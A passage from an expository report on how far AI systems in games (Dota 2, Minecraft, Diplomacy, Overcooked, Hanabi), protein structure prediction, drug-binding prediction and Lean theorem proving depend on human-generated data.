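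People also wrote rules that decided which items heroes bought, which abilities they improved and how they used the courier that delivers their purchases. The program played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. During training, it varied the shopping lists by inserting items that people usually buy for each hero, which was its only use of data from human games. AlphaStar had handled similar decisions by following build orders from replays.

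Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without shaping, in which they rewarded only winning and losing. To their surprise, the program learned to beat a handwritten bot consistently, though it needed much more practice. It reached 155 on a skill scale where random play is 0, the bot scored about 105 and the version that beat Team OG scored 254. A gap of 8 points means winning about four games in five, so 155 is far below champion level. But the run was also far smaller than the main one, and nobody knows how high it would eventually have scored. Neither result contradicts DeepMind's statement about StarCraft, which concerned prior knowledge in general, including a list of worthwhile events.

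### Minecraft

Minecraft is a game of gathering and building in a world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and then find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Diamonds are 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores. The player has no opponent, so self-play can't supply gradually harder tasks.

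In 2019 a group of researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, made finding a diamond in Minecraft the task of a contest called MineRL and supplied over 60 million recorded moments of human play. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, called the task "practically impossible" through naive random exploration. That is a weaker claim than saying demonstrations are necessary, and the proposal for the next year's contest, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), named better exploration techniques and reward shaping as alternatives. The organisers wanted to show that demonstrations could greatly reduce the practice a program needs, and they limited each entry to 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play.

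No entry in the 2019 MineRL competition found a diamond in Minecraft, even though the contest also rewarded each item on the way to one. The best team got as far as the last item needed before a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reported that seven of the top nine teams used the human data. The other two came eighth and ninth, with scores of about 8, against 62 for the winner. The runner-up scored 42 with a program that had learned from demonstrations alone.

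OpenAI then tried human data on a much larger scale. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker and colleagues used online videos of Minecraft, which don't show which keys the player pressed. They paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, then trained a model on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of video. A second model learned to imitate the labelled players. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for getting items on the way to a diamond pickaxe and, as in AlphaStar, penalized it for straying from the imitation-trained model. It found diamonds in about 20 percent of ten-minute games. A model that started from random weights earned almost no reward with the same reinforcement learning.

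DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, found diamonds without any human play. They released it in 2023 and published the full account in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The program learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action:

1. It compresses each image into a short code z. A memory h carries information forward according to hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action.
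2. From h, the model predicts the next code before seeing the next image. From h and z together, it predicts the reward and whether the game continues, and it reconstructs the image. Training reduces the errors in all of these.
3. Starting from situations it has really met, the program imagines about 15 steps ahead inside the model. It makes actions that lead to more predicted reward more likely, and a second network estimates the rewards that would come later.
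4. It plays the real game with the improved behaviour, which provides new data for the model.

Once a program has made one iron pickaxe by luck, the world model lets it practise that part of the game many times in simulation, without having to be lucky again. The model has no information about where the diamonds are.

Each run lasted 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at normal speed, and took roughly nine days on one graphics processor. Video PreTraining had used 720 processors for about as long. In the 2023 version, 24 of 40 runs found at least one diamond, the earliest after 29 million steps, while in the *Nature* version every run found at least one.

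DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game than Video PreTraining did. It chose from a short list of actions, some of which crafted an item in a single step, while OpenAI's model had to drag items around the screen with a mouse. DreamerV3 also received a reward for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and its designers made blocks break much faster. Breaking a log by hand normally means holding a button for three seconds, or 60 steps, which a player choosing at random from 25 actions would do about once in 10⁸⁴ attempts. People hold the button without thinking, so a program can learn to do so by imitating them, but DreamerV3 didn't need this skill because of the faster breaking.

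The amount of practice also matters. DreamerV3 took more than three times as many steps to find its first diamond as MineRL allowed, so its success does not refute the organisers' view that demonstrations save practice. Hafner returned to human data for that reason. Dreamer 4, which he and two colleagues released in September 2025, learned from about 2,500 hours of the contractors' recordings and then practised only in its world model, not in the real game. It found diamonds using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, though in fewer than one game in a hundred. This method could suit robots, for which random practice is slow and can cause damage.

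### The outcome in each game

In StarCraft II, programs that play at a professional level have still needed human games, though later ones needed far fewer. OpenAI Five reached champion level in Dota 2 without imitating human players, but it used a human-designed reward, handwritten rules for shopping and a few statistics from human games. DreamerV3 learned to find a diamond in Minecraft without any demonstrations, in a version with faster digging and simpler controls. With the game's ordinary controls or a tight limit on practice, the best-known successes still rely on recordings of people playing.

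## Diplomacy and Hanabi: playing well with people

In StarCraft II and Minecraft, human examples led programs to good play that they might have found by themselves with enough practice. But when a program has to cooperate with people, practice can fail because good play depends on what those people expect, and the program can't work that out from the rules.

### The minimax guarantee and its limits

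Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be a player's average payoff from strategy π against an opponent's strategy σ. A minimax strategy is a π that makes the worst case, the minimum of u(π, σ) over all σ, as high as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ).

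In a balanced game, where neither side has an advantage, this value is 0. A minimax player therefore doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against a champion, a beginner or someone who always plays rock.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound forms of self-play converge to such a strategy. They therefore need no information about the opponent, though real programs can fall short of this ideal, as KataGo did.

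There is no such guarantee when players must cooperate. Suppose two people approach each other in a narrow corridor. Each gets 1 point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and nothing if they bump into each other.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Program keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, both players keeping left and both keeping right, because in either case neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a program begins self-play by keeping left 51 percent of the time, left earns 0.51 points on average and right earns 0.49. Training makes left more likely, which increases its advantage, until the program always keeps left. If it starts at 49 percent, it ends up always keeping right. Either way it gets a perfect score with its own copy, but a program that keeps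 left scores 0 with people who keep right. More self-play won't help, because the program already gets the highest possible reward.

A single look at people in the corridor would show which choice they make. But real games can involve many such choices. Twenty independent two-way choices allow about a million equally good combinations, and people may use only a few of them.

### Diplomacy without human games

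Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Only one player can win outright, but players need each other's help to make progress. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

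If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Players who finish with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59, 33 and 8 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each.

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, and earlier programs had used human games to narrow them down. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) described DORA, a program that learned without human games or intermediate rewards. One network proposes plausible orders for each player, and a second estimates the value of the positions that would follow. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals. It then randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds to the proposals any variant that does better against that equilibrium.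 Training adjusts both networks to match the results.

This worked very well in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, France against Austria. DORA won 87 percent of the points in 26 games against top players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. An opponent that the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA still won about 86 percent of the time, even against its most robust version. But DORA did not need human games to handle the huge number of possible orders.

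The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot and the weaker DipNet had both learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
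| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored 11.0 percent among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, so DORA's low score doesn't show that it was the weaker player. The two DORA runs are the best evidence for multiple equilibria. They differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other, as two corridor programs would if they had settled on different sides.

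The program that scored 36.3 percent began with networks that had learned from human games. During its practice games, the network that proposed orders stayed fixed, while the one that valued positions improved. SearchBot with the same newer network design scored only 13.9 percent among six ordinary SearchBots, so the design doesn't explain the program's success. Training on human data had led the program towards an equilibrium that suited human-like partners, and it did as badly among DORAs as SearchBot did.

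### Diplodocus and Cicero

Starting from human play isn't enough if training then drifts away from it. For their next program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a lasting penalty. They first trained a model τ to imitate people. Each player i in the program's calculations then maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)),

where uᵢ is the expected payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and a runs over the possible sets of orders. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when πᵢ matches the human model and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the others' play is fixed and Q(a) is the payoff from a, the best choice is to make πᵢ(a) proportional to τᵢ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

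Suppose people choose A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent. If both are equally good, the program keeps these proportions. If B is worth 0.05 more, its share rises to 15 percent when λ is 0.1 and to 94 percent when λ is 0.01. With a small λ, the program abandons human habits when it gains by doing so, but still follows them when choosing between equally good conventions. AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play mainly helped it explore.

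Diplodocus treats λ as varying between players. On most turns it plans as if the other players' values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, but it uses 0.0001 to choose its own orders. It therefore plans for fairly humanlike play from the others and responds with nearly the best play it can find.

The team tested four programs (two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and one other) in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, higher than anyone else who played more than two games. A rating that adjusted for opponents' strength ranked them first and third. The margins of error, about 4 points each, are too wide to show that either version was better than the best people.

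DORA averaged 13 percent, close to an equal share, and came 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. So a program with conventions unlike those of human players was not helpless among people of mixed ability, but it was far from the superhuman level it had reached in the two-player game.

Human data is much harder to avoid when a program has to talk with people. Bakhtin and colleagues noted that a program that developed its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in November 2022, plays full Diplomacy, with private written negotiations, and it needed human dialogue as well as human moves. Meta took a language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on messages from about 40,000 online games. Cicero chose its moves with a planning method similar to Diplodocus's, and its messages had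 to fit those moves. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

### Overcooked: a varied set of partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that collaboration in general would "require us to go beyond self-play to explicitly account for human behavior". One reason they gave was that a program that plans for good play gains when an opponent makes a mistake but loses when a partner does. They tested their claim in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score, and must fill pots with onions and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and used it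 as a practice partner to train another program by reinforcement learning. This program did better with real people than self-play programs in most kitchens, though the advantage was smaller than in simulation.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a program could do without the recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

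1. Train 32 partners separately by self-play and save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new program to play well with all of them.

The separate runs settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen, and the early versions stand in for clumsy players. These partners can't adapt, so the new program has to adapt to them. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soup than a program trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it, though the preference was barely significant. Without the early versions in training, deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

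That refutes the general claim for Overcooked, but it doesn't show that human data are useless there. The human model in the comparison had learned from half of 25 recorded games, and more data might have produced a better partner. Other work has improved on fictitious co-play, still without human games. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh rewarded the practice partners for differing in their conventions, and people scored slightly higher with the resulting program than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They tested six programs with 73 people in two kitchens that their program hadn't trained in, and theirs did best. None of the other five programs had learned from human play, so the study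 doesn't show whether such data would have helped.

Overcooked suits this approach because its conventions are few and easy to see. For example, a cook who meets someone walking clockwise can turn around. People may also want something the score doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer steps than tomato soup, so all the practice partners make onion soup. The program trained with those partners then ruins the plans of a person who wants to make tomato soup.

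### Hanabi: what a hint means

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by building stacks of cards in order, and can give a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers in each other's hands. Good players use a hint to convey more than it literally reveals, such as "play your newest card", and a partner who reads it differently may throw away the wrong card.

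In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs separately by self-play to play Hanabi. The programs averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 with one another. One program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another treated the same hint as "play your second".

Their remedy, other-play, removes conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't affect the rules or scoring, so training shuffles the colour labels separately for each player. The program maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all such relabellings φ, where J is the team's score and π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies. A convention that depends on blue then fails in training. Suppose two strangers must choose the same one of ten levers, where nine are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A program trained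 by self-play settles on some 1-point lever, and a stranger trained the same way will pick the same one only a ninth of the time. A program trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with a different value.

Adding other-play raised the programs' average score with one another to 15.32, and to 22.07 when they also practised predicting which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. Even with the other-play program, they made enough mistakes to end the game early 45 percent of the time. They kept their points from those games, which the usual rules would take away.

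Other-play can't solve the corridor problem, however. Left and right are interchangeable there, so every strategy averages half a point under other-play's objective. The method avoids arbitrary conventions when there is a good alternative, but it can't determine which one people have chosen.

A later method, off-belief learning, makes a program interpret its partner's moves as if a fixed reference player had made them, so that hints start with their literal meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reported that people still considered programs with handwritten rules better teammates than programs that had learned. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study with 241 people, reported that off-belief programs received some of the highest teamwork ratings.

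### Language models and written conventions

Many experienced online Hanabi players follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of signals and techniques. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used nearly 150,000 of these players' games to train bots that stand in for people. They released only 3,079 games to encourage methods that need little human data.

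In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues tried another source of knowledge. They gave language models two hours to write programs that would cooperate with unknown partners, and the models could test their programs only through self-play. In one condition, the models also received a written guide to the first level of H-group conventions. The finished programs played two-player Hanabi with the human-trained bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that strictly follows those first-level conventions.

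| Program | Average with human-trained bots | Average with Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play network guided by Astra's programs | 21.75 | 21.97 |
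| The bots with their own copies | 23.80 | 21.05 |

Off-belief learning did very well with the human-trained bots, so a program can work out much of what people do in Hanabi from the game itself. Off-belief learning failed with Will-Hanabi because it had no way to learn that bot's signals. The guide made a large difference to Fable's score with Will-Hanabi but slightly lowered it with the other bots, perhaps because their play reflects a wider range of techniques. The best results came from a network that trained by self-play while also learning to match the moves of Astra's programs.

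Even without the guide, these programs depended partly on people, because the language models had learned from human text. The four main models in the study scored 83 to 89 percent on a quiz about the conventions. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain everything, though. Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens in a newer version of Overcooked, yet its programs cooperated with one another better than those of any earlier method tested. However, all these partners were bots, and people may be less predictable.

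To play these games well with people, programs still needed to know people's conventions, meaning which of several workable ways of cooperating their partners actually use. People define success here, much as they do when they judge a language model's answers. A program can manage without knowing the convention in advance if it can prepare for the likely ones and quickly recognize which one its partner is using, as in Overcooked. Cicero's English and Hanabi's agreed signals have to be learned from people, though for Hanabi a short written guide provided much of what researchers had previously extracted from thousands of games.

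## Protein structure: training on predicted structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold up, and the folded shape largely determines what a protein does in a living cell. For decades, the only reliable way to find that shape was to measure it in a laboratory. Physics settles the shape, much as the rules of Go settle who has won, so a good enough simulation could in principle produce training data without a laboratory. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explained in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this approach had failed because simulating even a moderate-sized protein takes too much computation and the available models of protein physics aren't accurate enough.

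Programs therefore learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they measure. In 2021 these measurements covered about 100,000 unique proteins, while biologists knew billions of sequences (the order of the amino acids in a chain). Machines read sequences cheaply, but measuring a single structure can take months or years.

The bottleneck that Jumper and colleagues described was that too few proteins had known structures, and they offered prediction as the remedy. They did not say that the archive of known structures was too small to train a good predictor. They noted that earlier methods usually fell far short of laboratory accuracy unless somebody had already measured the structure of a close relative of the protein. The stronger claim that a lack of measurements limits the predictors themselves is easier to find in later work on drug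 molecules.

### How AlphaFold 2 learned from its own predictions

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, described by Jumper and colleagues, entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

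Most of the examples in AlphaFold 2's final training were structures that no laboratory had measured. The procedure is a form of self-distillation:

1. The team trained a first network on PDB structures released up to April 2018.
2. That network predicted structures for 355,993 varied sequences. For each one it also received the full set of related sequences from other organisms.
3. The team kept the predictions that the network rated as likely to be accurate.
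4. They trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from the predictions and 25 percent from the PDB. The new network received only a random stretch of each longer protein, and only a sample of the related sequences for the predicted ones.

Training on predicted structures helps because the second network receives less input than the first. If the inputs were identical, the second network might only learn to reproduce the first, mistakes included, since the predictions contain nothing the first could not already produce. Instead, it must reach the same structure from part of the information, so it learns to manage with weaker evidence. In AlphaGo Zero, search played a similar role by giving the network a better target than its own first guess.

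However, no step in this loop checks the predicted structures against experiment. The loop selects them using the network's estimate of its own accuracy, which it learned from measured structures. Such estimates are useful but imperfect. The finished program's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy on 10,795 newer protein chains. AlphaFold 2 went through the cycle only once and continued to train on measured structures, which limits the degradation that repeated training on model outputs can cause.

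Jumper and colleagues reported that self-distillation on predicted structures considerably improved accuracy, but that the same design also reached high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone. The existing archive was therefore large enough to train a well-designed network.

The network's design made up for some of the missing data. The distance between two amino acids can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third, so the network repeatedly updates what it has computed about each pair using the pairs that both form with a third amino acid. Its last stage treats a rotated protein as the same protein, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. Marcus wanted this kind of built-in structure in AI systems, and Jumper and colleagues credited it with making the network learn far more efficiently from limited data.

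### Evidence from evolution

AlphaFold 2 also used another kind of measurement, protein sequences, which were plentiful. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids in a chain touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation makes the 20th larger, the protein may stop working unless the 75th becomes smaller. The two positions will then tend to change together in related proteins from thousands of species, so a program can infer that they are close without anybody having measured the structure.

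BFD, one of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for related sequences, contains 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. The program's accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, but finding more than 100 improves it little. Jumper and colleagues also reran the program on the CASP proteins without some of the databases. Removing BFD lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on GDT, a scale from 0 to 100, and removing another large collection, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, because each had made up for the absence of the other.

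People collected these sequences too, some of them from soil and seawater. But sequencing a protein costs much less than measuring its structure, so the supply of sequences grew far faster. Using them reduced the number of measured structures that training required.

### Millions of predicted structures

DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company, Isomorphic Labs, released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its developers again trained it partly on predicted structures, including some from an earlier AlphaFold version. The earlier version's predictions helped correct the new network's tendency to predict compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

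AlphaFold 3 replaced some of AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry with a general-purpose transformer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, pointed out in *SeedFold* that transformers generalise poorly from small datasets. They therefore assembled 26.5 million training structures, 147 times the number of experimental structures they had (180,540). The rest were AlphaFold 2 predictions, of which they took 3.3 million from a public database and computed 23 million themselves. AlphaFold 2 had learned efficiently because of its built-in geometry, and its predictions passed some of what it had learned to a network without that geometry.

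The measured structures still had a large influence. SeedFold drew half of its training examples from them, so on average each measured structure appeared about 146 times as often as each predicted one.

Zhou and colleagues tested what the predictions contributed by continuing to train a partly trained model with and without the predicted structures of single proteins. Without them, accuracy within protein chains fell at once. The effect on how chains fit together was smaller, at least in the short run. The model therefore relied on the predictions at that stage, but the test does not show how well it would have done if it had never received them.

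Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, ran a more direct test at Apple. They trained the same model on four growing collections:

- about 160,000 PDB structures;
- those plus 270,000 predictions for well-studied proteins;
- those plus 1.9 million more varied predictions;
- an extended version with 8.6 million varied predictions in place of the 1.9 million.

SimpleFold's accuracy tended to rise as it trained on more distinct structures. The model has no components designed specifically for proteins and doesn't look up related sequences, though it relies on a language model trained on protein sequences. Its largest version still did worse than AlphaFold 2, whose predictions were part of SimpleFold's training data. On a set of CASP proteins, it averaged 0.72 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. The gap was much smaller on an easier set,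 where SimpleFold averaged 0.84 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.86.

SeedFold shows that a model trained largely on predicted structures can compete with the best models. In its developers' comparison, it was slightly more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and placed antibodies correctly on their targets in 53 percent of cases, against 48 percent for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 did better on proteins bound to DNA, with 79 percent against SeedFold's 73. SeedFold might not have led everywhere because its added predictions contained only single proteins. But its network also differed from AlphaFold 3's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

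### Drug molecules are a harder test

Most medicines work by binding to a protein. Chemists call the binding molecule a ligand and its exact position in the protein a pose. A good prediction of the pose can help them improve the molecule. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the protein and the ligand together, a method called co-folding.

Evolution provides much less evidence about newly synthesised molecules, because they have no relatives in other species. Measured examples are also rarer. Only about 2 percent of the public protein structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and its open-source counterpart OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

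Researchers in this field have claimed that data is a bottleneck. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, called dependence on the PDB's limited and biased data "a persistent bottleneck" for all co-folding systems. The University of Oxford, in *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026), blamed a shortage of experimental data for much of AI's limited success in predicting how drugs bind. Both were also presenting a remedy. Dobles and colleagues work mainly at Genesis Molecular AI, which makes synthetic training data, and Oxford helped to found OpenBind, a project that measures new structures.

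Runs N' Poses, a benchmark by a team at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, provides independent evidence. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. The team scored each complex's similarity to the training data by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that an earlier structure covers by how well the two ligands overlap. For example, if an earlier structure covers half the pocket and the ligands overlap by 40 percent, the similarity is 20 percent. In the version of the benchmark on Polaris, 477 complexes have a similarity of 80 percent or more and only 76 fall below 20 percent.

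A pose usually counts as correct if its error is less than 2 ångströms. Innovations in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Co-Folding Models* reported that the success rate fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20 percent for the most novel poses. The benchmark's makers concluded that the programs largely memorise poses. Morehead and Cheng (2024) used a different benchmark and also found that new kinds of pose are difficult for AlphaFold 3, although co-folding generally did better than older methods.

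A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar complexes doesn't by itself prove that more data would help, since those complexes might also be harder for other reasons. But some of the mistakes look like memorisation. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, by the computational chemist Walters, describes a test with ligands that bind away from a protein's main pocket. The program Boltz-2 put most of them in the main pocket anyway, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from the right place. The PDB has hundreds of structures with ligands in main pockets and only a few with ligands elsewhere. Walters wrote that many people favour this imbalance as the explanation, but he didn't think anyone had a clear answer.

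A study of Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, had more favourable results. Its researchers had measured how 551 ligands bind to Mac1 but had not published the structures, so no program could have trained on them. They compared predictions with the 489 clearest cases. AlphaFold 3 and another co-folding program, Chai-1, got about 70 percent of the poses right, and Boltz-2 got 53 percent. A conventional docking program, which fits the ligand into a fixed protein structure, got 40 percent. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike any in its training data as on familiar ones.

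These results are compatible with Runs N' Poses because Mac1 was not new to the programs. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the programs' training data ended. The programs could apparently handle new molecules in a pocket from their training data, but they did badly when the pocket changed. In 20 cases a loop of the protein had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of them. How much the shortage matters therefore depends on the project. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters reported optimists' point that most drug research concerns familiar proteins.

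### New data for drug binding

Developers have since tried several ways around the shortage. Genesis Molecular AI trained its model, Pearl, on structures made by physics-based methods, which placed varied virtual ligands in proteins of known structure. This is a smaller problem than simulating how a whole protein folds, which takes too much computation. Pearl used no private measurements. Dobles and colleagues also trained a smaller version of the model with increasing shares of synthetic data, drawn from 582,065 structures based on 910 proteins, with about 640 ligands for each protein. Success on a fixed test set rose with each increase.

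That is good evidence that the synthetic structures helped, though the company hasn't said exactly how it made them. Dobles and colleagues acknowledged that memorisation remained. In one example, both Pearl and Boltz-2 put a ligand of a coronavirus enzyme in a part of the pocket that was common in the training data, but the ligand bound in a part that the training data lacked.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a private system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. Clinical Laboratory International gave the success rates as 50 percent for IsoDDE and 23.3 percent for AlphaFold 3. So about 20 percent was not a fixed limit, but outsiders can't tell how the company exceeded it. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Isomorphic's head of machine learning said its data strategy includes public data, synthetic data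 and sources it will try to license. The version the company tested differs from those it has built for partners using other data sources.

Scientists outside Isomorphic disagreed about whether private data explained these results. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that the company had tried to get access to drug firms' private structures, so nobody outside knew how much these had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was seeing gains with public data. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on OpenFold3, thought such good results on unfamiliar molecules suggested a new method.

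The effect of private measurements is much clearer in a project run by Apheris, a Berlin company. Drug firms own thousands of structures that they keep private because publishing them could help competitors. Apheris uses federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own computers and shares what the model has learned but not the structures. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda tuned OpenFold3 this way in under ten weeks. They used 20,167 private structures, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, and tested the result on 1,056 others.

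| Model | Data beyond public measurements | Test | Correct poses, comparison model | Correct poses, new model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Physics-based synthetic structures | 111 structures from Genesis's own projects, best of five attempts | 36.6% (Boltz-1x) | 62.0% | Dobles and colleagues |
| IsoDDE | Synthetic; possibly licensed | Least familiar group in Runs N' Poses | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) | 50% | Clinical Laboratory International |
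| OpenFold3, tuned by five companies | 20,167 private measurements | 1,056 private structures | 28.9% (OpenFold3 before tuning) | 46.8% | Apheris |

The tests differ, so scores can't be compared across rows. Pearl and IsoDDE also differ from their comparison models in design, whereas the companies started from an existing model and trained it further on new data. Their gain of 18 percentage points came from about a ninth as many structures as SeedFold took from the PDB. The gain may be smaller on other structures, because the test structures may have resembled the new training data. Walters explained that drug firms tend to measure hundreds of similar ligands on a few proteins. Apheris, which reported the result, sells the technology.

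OpenBind is trying to speed up measurement with automated chemistry and X-ray imaging. Its first release, in May 2026, contained structures of 699 compounds bound to a single viral protein. The project aims for 500,000 structures in five years.

For single proteins, machine learning only partly escaped the need for human-generated data. AlphaFold 2 reached high accuracy with structures that laboratories had already measured, and its successors added millions of predicted structures. But the models that made those predictions had themselves learned from the PDB, and developers kept measured structures in their training data. For drugs that bind in unfamiliar ways, models still largely need measurements. Synthetic structures have reduced that need, but they too start from measured proteins, and drug companies still found it worthwhile to pool measurements that they would not show one another.

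## Theorem proving: generated problems and machine-checked proofs

AlphaFold 2 learned partly from predicted structures that nobody had checked against experiment. In mathematics, a computer can check a generated example completely if it is a formal proof, one written in a language so precise that it leaves no step to a reader's judgement. Most of the work described here uses Lean, which is both a language for such proofs and a program that checks them. This is a complete Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

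```
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem. P and Q stand for any two propositions, h is the assumption that both hold, and the goal, "Q and P", comes after the last single colon. The other lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller ones, Q and then P. The second half of the assumption, h.2, proves Q, and the first half, h.1, proves P. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would report an error, because h.1 proves P where the goal is Q. The tactics build a full logical argument, which a small core program called the kernel checks.

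A Lean proof can use only what somebody has already defined or proved in Lean. Much of that is in Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain.

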